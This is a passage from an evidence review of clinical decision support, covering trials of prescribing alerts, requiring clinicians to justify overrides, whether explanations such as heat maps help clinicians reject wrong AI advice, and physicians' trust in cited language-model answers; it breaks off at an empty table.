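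Thirty of the trials also counted how many patients reached a clinical goal, such as healthy blood pressure, or avoided a bad outcome, such as bleeding, readmission to hospital or death. The median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points, and in the middle half of the trials it ranged from −0.7 to 1.9.

Software can give good advice and still have only a small effect on health. Suppose it leads doctors to treat 5.8 more patients in every 100, and the treatment prevents a bad outcome in one of every 20 people who receive it. The software then prevents 0.29 bad outcomes per 100 patients, about the same as the median improvement. Most of the other patients would have had the treatment anyway or still don't get it, and most people who take a useful drug would have been fine without it. Kwan and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to consider how strongly the recommended care affects health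 before adding another alert.

The same arithmetic explains why trials of alerts rarely show a health benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 9.0% to 8.7%, a trial would need about 140,000 patients in each group. The kidney trial had about 3,000 in each group, enough to detect a fall in its combined outcome from 24.5% to 19.6%. It was good evidence against a large benefit but could not rule out a small one.

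Smaller trials can be even less conclusive. Pradhan, Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 38 primary care clinics in Pennsylvania to an interruptive alert or no alert (*Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, 2024). The alert helped doctors ask about headaches, order treatment and consult a neurologist electronically. Doctors acted on 303 of 2,677 alerts (11.3%).

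After six months, patients' scores on a scale of how much headaches disrupted their lives had improved by just under two points more in the alert clinics than in the others. The researchers considered 2.3 points enough to matter to a patient. The confidence interval ran from a five-point advantage for the alert clinics to a 1.3-point disadvantage, so the alert may have helped patients, made no difference or done slight harm. Only 88 of the 203 patients provided information at six months. Patients at the same clinic also had much more similar scores than the researchers had expected, which made the trial less precise than planned.

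Most studies of prescribing alerts do not measure patients' health. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. The studies were often of poor quality. Improvements in prescribing were more common in before-and-after and time-series studies (50 of 56) than in randomised trials (8 of 13), and most of the non-randomised studies did not account for seasonal changes. All four studies that used only noninterruptive alerts reported better prescribing, but none was randomised.

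## Does making clinicians explain an override improve their decisions?

Clinicians can often dismiss an interruptive alert with one click. A hospital can make this harder by requiring them to give a reason first. Supporters of this requirement believe the pause may make clinicians think again about the patient. They also expect clinicians to consider whether their reason would convince colleagues, who may read it.

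A simpler possibility is that some clinicians change an order to avoid the nuisance of giving a reason. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature* analyses the antibiotic trial described below as increasing both effort and social influence. Whether clinicians are reconsidering their decision or avoiding effort matters when the advice is wrong. Reconsidering could help them reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, while extra effort only makes agreeing more attractive.

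### The antibiotic trial

Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, such as colds, yet doctors often prescribe antibiotics for them. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a large American trial, notes that most earlier attempts to reduce this prescribing assumed that doctors did not know the guidelines. If doctors already know them, more education will achieve little. The researchers therefore tried to influence doctors' social motives.

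Meeker and colleagues published the results in 2016. The 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of the following interventions, and educated clinicians in every group about the guidelines.

- Suggested alternatives: the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.
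- Accountable justification: the software asked clinicians to justify in writing any antibiotic they prescribed for one of these infections.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot of the same interventions. For accountable justification, clinicians saw an alert that summarised the guideline for the patient's diagnosis and prompted them to justify the prescription in free text. They were told that their answer would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If they wrote nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If they cancelled the prescription, they did not have to write anything and no such statement appeared.

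The table shows how often clinicians in the main trial prescribed antibiotics at visits where guidelines advised against them. The last two columns come from a follow-up by Linder and colleagues (2017), which CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* summarises. The follow-up was a separate analysis, so its starting rates differ slightly from those at month 18.

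| | Start of trial | Month 18 | Change beyond the control group's, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Start of follow-up | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) | 4.8% | 6.3% |

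Antibiotic prescribing fell by 18 percentage points with accountable justification and by 11 points in the control group, so only the seven-point difference is evidence that the intervention worked. That is still a large effect. If these clinicians had followed the control group's trend, they would have prescribed antibiotics at about 12% of visits, more than twice the actual rate.

However, the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from having to write a reason. Clinicians assigned to accountable justification also saw an alert and a summary of the guideline when prescribing, and the control group saw neither. The suggested alternatives intervention also appeared on screen but required no justification. Its estimated effect was only two points smaller, and the two confidence intervals overlap a great deal.

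### After the prompts stopped

Much of the benefit disappeared within a year after the researchers ended the interventions. The gap between the accountable justification and control groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, mostly because the accountable justification group began prescribing more again. The gap between the peer comparison and control groups shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5. Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the control group, but this alone does not prove that peer comparison had a longer-lasting effect than accountable justification.

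Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas peer comparison had never relied on prompts. Its monthly emails might also have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Having to justify prescriptions for 18 months does not seem to have given clinicians a lasting habit of reconsidering them. A hospital that wants the benefit probably has to keep the prompt. The follow-up does not show whether clinicians would eventually start filling in the box without thinking.

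### The pilot

In the pilot, Persell and colleagues randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic and found that accountable justification made no detectable difference to inappropriate prescribing (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). The rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all 28 clinicians, and it fell even among the four who received no intervention, from 12.3% to 3.4%.

The researchers suspect that clinicians prescribed more carefully because they knew someone was watching. All of them had completed an educational module and received up to $300 a month for taking part. Colleagues in the same clinic may also have influenced one another, a problem the main trial reduced by randomising whole practices. So little inappropriate prescribing remained that the pilot could have missed a useful effect. The pilot is therefore weak evidence against accountable justification,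 but it shows how much prescribing can change without it.

Clinicians in the pilot could have avoided the alert's request for an explanation by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. The mix of diagnoses showed no sign of this.

### A required reason that changed nothing

A trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals tested the required response more directly, because both groups saw an alert. It concerned patients taking warfarin with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a painkiller such as ibuprofen. The combination increases the risk of bleeding. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, gives the hypothesis that requiring prescribers to pause and enter a specific reason would make them order the combination less often. The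 control group saw the commercial software's ordinary message box, which warned against the combination but did not require a reason.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied 1,963 clinicians over about 16 months in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. Clinicians who had to respond to the alert gave up the order after 114 of 464 alerts (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the customised alert was, if anything, slightly worse.

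The interval is wide, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. If clinicians give up the order after 28% of passive alerts, an odds ratio between 0.69 and 2.16 means they would do so after roughly 15% to 35% of customised ones. A five-percentage-point improvement is possible, but a 20-point improvement is not plausible.

Several differences could explain why the antibiotic trial succeeded and this one did not. The antibiotic alert warned clinicians that colleagues could see their justification, while the warfarin trial's hypothesis was based only on the pause. This fits the idea that being seen by colleagues matters more than the pause, but the trials also differed in other ways. The antibiotic trial used volunteers, whereas the warfarin trial enrolled all the resident physicians and nurse practitioners who treated inpatients at the two hospitals. A doctor may also have a good reason to give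 a patient on warfarin a painkiller and can write it down without embarrassment, whereas an antibiotic for a cold is harder to defend.

The nearly hard stop that Strom's team tested in the same hospitals had a far larger effect. It was a much stronger obstacle than a box that accepts any answer. According to *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), the alert accepted only one reason, a particular type of pneumonia, and a clinician with any other reason had to contact the pharmacist.

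### What clinicians write

In ordinary use, many override reasons contain almost no information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. The software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu, but they chose "no overridden reason selected" 38% of the time and "physician approved override", which merely restates what happened, another 43%. Doctors could also type an explanation, but they did so for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

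Doctors who enter a useless reason for an override may still have made a good decision. When two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records, they judged 79% appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, however common each type was, so the percentage may not hold for all 4.2 million. Still, it suggests that many doctors had a good reason but did not record it.

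Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected data on 3.1 million alerts from ten American sites and found that the menus of override reasons were often poor. The menus had between three and 100 options, and seven sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues did not collect free-text reasons, partly because their earlier work had found that these sometimes contained passwords.

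The most common type of reason, at 40% of those given, was that the clinician would monitor the patient or take other precautions. This reason is informative only if the clinician follows through, and Slight and colleagues found the promised monitoring in only about a third of the charts they checked. At almost all of the ten sites, clinicians had to order the monitoring separately after closing the alert.

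Two of the sites required a reason for every override. Their clinicians overrode 92.7% of alerts, compared with 89.6% at the eight sites where a reason was optional. The sites differed in many other ways, so this does not show that requiring a reason increases overrides, but it also provides no evidence that the requirement alone makes clinicians heed more alerts.

Wright and colleagues say that other users often cannot see override reasons, and that the reasons rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital. A clinician who selects "defer to pharmacist" may therefore be handing responsibility to a pharmacist who never learns of it. If clinicians change their behaviour because they expect colleagues to read their reasons, most menus of this kind are unlikely to have much effect.

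Hospitals have other reasons to collect explanations. A record that the doctor knew about the risk may matter in a malpractice case, and can save a pharmacist from having to call the doctor. Frequent complaints that an alert is inaccurate can also help a hospital decide which alerts to remove, although clinicians' random answers make these data less reliable.

### Comparing systems across trials

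Roshanov and colleagues analysed 162 randomised trials of decision support and found that the odds of success were 11.23 times as high for systems that required a reason for overriding advice as for those that did not (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72). They counted a system as successful if it significantly improved care or patients' health on the trial's main measure, or on at least half of its measures if there was no single main one. By this standard, 58% of the trials succeeded.

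This was a meta-regression, an analysis used to find features that successful trials share. Each trial randomly assigned clinicians or patients to decision support or usual care. But nobody randomly chose which systems would require a reason, so something else may explain those systems' success.

Suppose that systems succeed 80% of the time in hospitals with strong support from management and 40% of the time elsewhere, whether or not they require a reason for an override. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 systems that require a reason are in well-supported hospitals, compared with 40 of the 130 that don't. Then 14 of the 20 systems that require a reason succeed (70%), compared with 68 of the other 130 (52%). The odds ratio is 2.1, even though requiring a reason has no effect.

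A difference in management support of this size could explain an odds ratio near the lower end of the confidence interval, but it would not explain one of 11. Roshanov and colleagues adjusted for several features of the systems but could not assess leadership, institutional support, training or ease of use. Hospitals may also have required reasons mainly for their most important and accurate alerts, which clinicians would have been more likely to follow anyway. The researchers describe their analysis as observational and call for trials that compare the same system with and without the requirement.

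Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. In the meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues, systems that required clinicians to document a reason improved care by 4.8 percentage points more than other systems (0.1 to 9.6). This was also a comparison across trials, and their final model, which considered several features together, did not include the requirement.

Van de Velde, Heselmans, Roshanov and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, instead looked for trials that directly compared two versions of decision support. In the one trial that adjusted for initial differences between the groups, requiring a response improved adherence to the advice by 0.1 percentage points. In three others, adherence fell by a median of 2.0 points. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, but these trials avoid the main weakness of the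 meta-regression. On balance, simply requiring a response probably does little, and accountable justification may work because it adds publicity or a clear guideline.

### When the advice is wrong

In all of these studies, following the advice counts as an improvement. That is reasonable for the antibiotic alert, because the guideline is clear and the software did not show the alert for patients with conditions such as heart failure, to whom the guideline might not apply. It is less reasonable for alerts that are often wrong.

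A demand for reasons that applies only to overrides makes agreement cheaper than disagreement. Consider a clinician who thinks that an alert has a probability *q* of being wrong. Suppose that following a wrong alert and rejecting a right one would do the same amount of harm, *H*, and that giving a reason costs her *c* in time and trouble, measured on the same scale. If she weighs these up, she overrides the alert only when

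$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2H}$$

If giving a reason takes no effort, a clinician overrides an alert whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the effort matters to her a fifth as much as the harm from a wrong decision, she overrides only when she is more than 60% sure that the alert is wrong, so she follows some alerts that she thinks are probably wrong. The effect should be small when a serious injury is possible, because typing a sentence is trivial by comparison, and larger when the possible harm is minor or she is in a hurry.

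This calculation leaves out any benefit from stopping to write a reason. If writing one makes a clinician examine the case more carefully, she may get better at telling right alerts from wrong ones, and this could outweigh the pressure to agree. But a clinician who immediately accepts a wrong alert never has to write a reason, so the requirement does not help her notice the error.

Whether requiring a reason helps overall depends on how often the software is wrong. The clinician in the earlier example could correct 20 wrong answers by following the software, but she could also abandon 10 right ones. If having to give a reason raised her RAIR from 0.5 to 0.6, she would correct two more errors. If it also lowered her RSR from 1.0 to 0.8, she would abandon two right answers, cancelling the gain.

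Roshanov and colleagues warn that requiring reasons becomes dangerous when doctors accept recommendations just to avoid giving one, and cite the patients whose treatment the nearly hard stop delayed. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, who often complied with false alarms, also had to give a reason to override an alert. This requirement might have contributed, but the experiment cannot show whether it did because it had no group that could override alerts without a reason. Removing the dismiss button from the flu alert at NYU also made it easier to agree than to decline, since nurses had to select a reason to decline.

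An obvious remedy is to ask clinicians for a reason whether they accept or reject the advice. The effort of explaining, *c*, would then be the same for both choices and would not affect which one they made. Clinicians about to follow a wrong alert would also have to stop and explain why. The antibiotic and warfarin trials did not test this, since they asked for reasons only from clinicians who went against the advice. Some systems ask clinicians to confirm that they agree, but clicking to confirm takes much less thought than explaining.

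A useful trial would compare three versions of the same alert: one with no request for a reason, one with a request only after overrides, and one with a request after both overrides and acceptances. Reviewers would have to check acceptances as well as overrides. The third version would create more work, and the entries from Riyadh suggest that many of the extra explanations would be worthless. A hospital could limit the work by requesting reasons for a random sample of acceptances, or only on alerts where wrongly accepting or wrongly overriding the advice would be serious.

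## Do explanations from predictive systems help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Software that classifies images or predicts risk can also display reasons for its advice, which clinicians might use to tell right advice from wrong. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A feature list ranks the facts about the patient, such as age or blood pressure, that raised or lowered a risk estimate. Other systems show similar cases.

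An explanation may help a clinician reject wrong advice by showing that the reasoning behind it is poor. If a system diagnoses pneumonia and its heat map highlights the patient's collarbone, the doctor should give the diagnosis little weight. But she may not check the heat map, or may not know what a good one looks like. An explanation can also make advice more convincing simply by being there, which would lead her to follow more advice, both right and wrong.

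Checking explanations carefully helps a doctor only if wrong advice tends to come with bad explanations. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and its explanation looks bad in 12 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. The advice is then wrong 60% of the time when the explanation looks bad, and 10% of the time when it looks good. If explanations looked bad equally often for right and wrong advice, checking them would not help her tell the two apart. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of text and visual explanations in clinical decision support, found that explanations helped when they and the advice were both right or both wrong. When the advice was wrong, a correct explanation misled users into agreeing with the advice.

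### A deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each participant read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They had no computer advice for the first two patients, advice from a model for the next six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague for the last.

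Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heat map on the X-ray. For the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in people over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had meant these explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

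The table adds the published changes in accuracy to the baseline of 73%.

| Advice | Accuracy without heat map | Accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | about 76% (+2.9 points) | about 77% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | about 62% (−11.3 points) | about 64% (−9.1 points) |

With the biased models, heat maps raised accuracy by 2.2 points, about a fifth of what had been lost, but the gain was not statistically significant. They seemed to help nearly as much with the standard model (1.5 points), so there is little sign that they helped clinicians notice the bias. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

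The heat maps may have been harder to interpret than the researchers thought. The clinicians were not radiologists, and a coloured patch of bone is suspicious only to someone who understands that the colour marks what influenced the model. But even a clinician who understood the heat map would not have known from it that the diagnosis was wrong, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia. She would still have had to judge the case without relying on the prediction she had already seen.

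This was an online survey of a fairly young group of clinicians, and it tested only one type of explanation. It is good evidence that heat maps are an unreliable safeguard against wrong advice, but a plain sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better.

In a later study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tried hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with the same three conditions. When the model was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and these clinicians left more patients untreated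 than those who worked without AI.

These clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, much as the students in the prescribing experiment seemed to relax when no alert appeared. Yet they had all ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction could be either positive or negative. The effect was stronger in clinicians who had never used AI at work, so it may weaken as more clinicians use it. However, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital could not do that, so it would show some wrong predictions.

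### Explanations that look plausible

The biased model's heat maps were deliberately bad, but a wrong diagnosis can also come with an explanation that looks reasonable. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2024 study that tested this with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Between April and September 2022, each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and then received advice from a fictitious AI tool, which was right about six and wrong about two.

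One group saw local explanations, which boxed the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The other saw global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Three radiologists made both kinds by hand to resemble the output of a good system.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
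| Physician correct when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 20 seconds | 24 seconds |

Boxes clearly improved accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they made only a small difference, which could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the experiment could have missed appreciable harm. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers call this simple trust, or reliance without verification.

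On these figures, the boxes lead to more correct diagnoses overall unless the advice is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, so a hospital with an accurate system could reasonably prefer them. But the boxes help by getting physicians to accept right advice, and the results don't suggest that they help physicians reject wrong advice. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either type of explanation is better than none.

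The physicians did not seem to notice the effect, since they rated the advice about equally useful with either explanation. When the advice was correct, the benefit of boxes also depended on the confidence figure shown with it. Non-radiologists benefited only when the figure was high, and radiologists only when it was low.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four versions of a display and found a similar pattern. The simplest version gave only the overall advice, while the richest added an explanation and a separate verdict for each type of data. With the richest version, participants followed more of the correct advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8% for the simplest) but rejected less of the incorrect advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%).

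Because the advice was right in 75% of cases, the richest version still led to a higher share of appropriate decisions (66.9%, compared with 61.8%). If the advice had been right only half the time, the share would have been about 56% for both versions. The extra information made people more willing to agree with the advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Citations in language models' answers may have the same effect, since Chanda and colleagues found that physicians resisted fewer wrong answers when a citation supported them.

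### Labelling advice as AI

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clinicians check advice more carefully when they are told it comes from a computer. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each read eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors were told that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

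The label made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy, although the estimates don't rule out a modest effect. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought AI had produced it, but its mistakes still misled them. The other doctors showed no such preference. Jackson and colleagues mention two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when told it came from a human, so labels may matter in some settings.

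Gaube and colleagues also found that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both cases with inaccurate advice, while 28% and 17% got both right. The researchers suggest that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice, but two cases per doctor are too few to show this. Radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong, so if they were all equally susceptible, about a quarter would be wrong both times and about a quarter right both times. The actual figures are only slightly higher.

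The 2024 experiment on boxes and typical images reused these eight cases, and its physicians were right about a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong. In Gaube's experiment, which gave no explanations, radiologists were right about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians about 38%. Plausible explanations may have made the wrong advice more persuasive, but this comparison is weak because the experiments recruited different doctors and may have scored their answers differently.

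### Physicians who rejected unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study from Imperial College London, found much more resistance to wrong advice. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommended dose of each, with four kinds of explanation. The physician could revise her doses, and she said whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

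The researchers invented all six recommendations that each physician received. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, which includes physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Including them is reasonable if the colleague would have caught the error. But the 29% rate for safe advice excludes such requests, so the two rates are not comparable. Physicians also wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, compared with 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. The unsafe advice prompted some of these requests, but many physicians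 would have asked anyway.

Stopping 29% of safe recommendations could be a problem in practice, where probably fewer than one in three recommendations are unsafe. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. However, stopping safe advice is not necessarily a mistake, because experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis and the physician may have a good alternative.

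Unsafe advice still influenced some prescriptions. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help. The researcher playing the nurse also argued with each physician about one unsafe recommendation, and persuaded two junior doctors to allow it.

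There is little evidence that physicians recognised the unsafe advice because of the explanations. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. On average, their eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated a type of explanation highly did not look at it more.

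The study had so few physicians that it could have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations. A quick look might also be enough to spot a bad reason. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have rejected as much unsafe advice without them. Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look at the chart or monitor much more after unsafe advice, so they may simply have recognised that the dose was dangerous.

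### Why the results differ

The most likely reason for the difference is how obvious the errors were. In the Michigan experiment, the explanation was meant to look wrong, but the diagnosis was often plausible. In the Imperial simulation, the advice itself looked wrong. An intensive care physician can tell without a feature list that a patient with high blood pressure shouldn't get much more of a drug that raises it.

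The American sepsis experiment described earlier supports this. Its bad advice came from a real model and was less extreme. Physicians were about as likely to adopt the exact plan when it was poor as when it was good, though they often adjusted poor plans.

Sivaraman and colleagues had also checked the model against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, following its advice was associated with better outcomes than the treatment the patients' own clinicians had chosen. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, and for those whose reasonable treatment options varied widely. These are also cases in which experienced physicians disagree, so a mistake is harder to recognise. A simulation that uses extreme doses may therefore overstate how well clinicians would catch a real system's errors.

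Expertise probably also matters. The Imperial physicians were judging treatments they use regularly, whereas the Michigan participants had to interpret heat maps on X-rays but were not radiologists. In Gaube's experiment, radiologists resisted wrong advice more often than other doctors but were still wrong about half the time, so expertise only partly protects against mistakes that are hard to see.

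The Imperial physicians could also ask for help. Junior doctors did so in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Juniors were slightly less likely than seniors to stop unsafe advice themselves (79% compared with 83%), but slightly more likely to stop it or ask for help (94% compared with 91%). Neither difference was statistically significant. A hospital where a junior doctor can easily reach a senior colleague may be safer than the online experiments suggest, provided that the colleague looks at the patient and doesn't just defer to the same advice.

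Other features of the simulation may have encouraged caution. The researchers told physicians that the system had not yet been tested prospectively, gave them plenty of time, and had them choose doses before seeing the advice. The physicians also knew they were being observed. The researchers varied none of these conditions, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### The wider evidence

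Jackson and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025 and found 13 that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the system less when it explained wrong advice.

These counts are only a rough guide, because they give a small study as much weight as a large one. The overall effect also depends on how often the advice was wrong. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive will look beneficial in an experiment where most of the advice is right and harmful where most of it is wrong, even if clinicians respond to it in the same way.

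Some of the most encouraging results come from experiments in which the advice was always right. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes Gaube's follow-up experiment, in which annotations on X-rays improved the accuracy of doctors who were not radiologists. Radiologists improved slightly, but not significantly. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also included only cases with correct advice. These studies show that explanations can reduce under-reliance, but not whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice.

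An explanation may also add little to an accurate prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Without help, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the system's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

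In later studies, explanations sometimes improved performance and occasionally reduced trust in wrong advice, so the case against them is less one-sided than the 2023 experiment alone might suggest. But these studies also support the earlier warning that clinicians often can't use explanations to tell which advice is wrong. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for appropriate trust instead of more trust. Only two of their 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time, so the evidence doesn't rule out that clinicians could learn to use explanations better with practice and feedback.

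### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians like explanations. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All considered transparency important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its results increases their trust. The same proportion agreed that over-reliance on AI could harm patients.

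The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses, and showed them three pairs of mock alerts that suggested changing a patient's intravenous fluid from ordinary saline to a balanced solution. Ten preferred an opt-in alert, which let them accept or reject the change, to an opt-out alert that made the change by default. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the evidence over a short recommendation, and two wanted a short message with a link. Eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, partly because they were tired of seeing the term.

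This study measured clinicians' preferences, and none of them used the alerts to treat patients, so it cannot show which version would lead to fewer mistakes. Each pair also differed in several ways, and every participant saw the pairs in the same order. Seven of the 11 participants chose the fuller explanation, but with so small a sample, that result is compatible with 35% to 85% support among similar clinicians.

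The preference for opt-in alerts is probably the safest to follow, since an automatic change could reach the patient without anyone considering it. The case for the fuller explanation is weaker, because the Imperial physicians also rated explanations as useful, but their ratings did not match how much they looked at the explanations.

Leaving out the mention of AI may make an alert more acceptable without making it safer. The radiologists in Gaube's study thought less of advice labelled as AI but were no better at rejecting its errors, so removing the label might reduce accuracy very little. But a clinician who doesn't know that a model produced the advice cannot ask whether it suits her patient. One physician at Emory worried that such systems could harm groups of patients for whom there is little data. To find out whether the wording and the label affect safety, researchers would need to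 include patients for whom the balanced fluid is the wrong choice and count how often clinicians accept that recommendation with each version of the alert.

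## How do citations, stated confidence and warnings change trust in language models' answers?

A language model's answer often comes with links or quoted passages. Like heat maps, these citations are meant to help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, with the advantage that clinicians already know how to read a guideline. A model can also state how confident it is, and the major chatbots carry a general warning that they make mistakes. Most experiments on these features have studied members of the public, but the most detailed one on citations studied physicians.

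### Physicians and cited answers

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, nearly all of them past residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds. They marked each cited passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The study invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

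The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better on these questions by always accepting it.

Overall, the physicians accepted 64.3% of the right corrections (RAIR) and rejected 64.6% of the wrong ones (RSR). Both rates varied greatly with what the physician thought of the citations.

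| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
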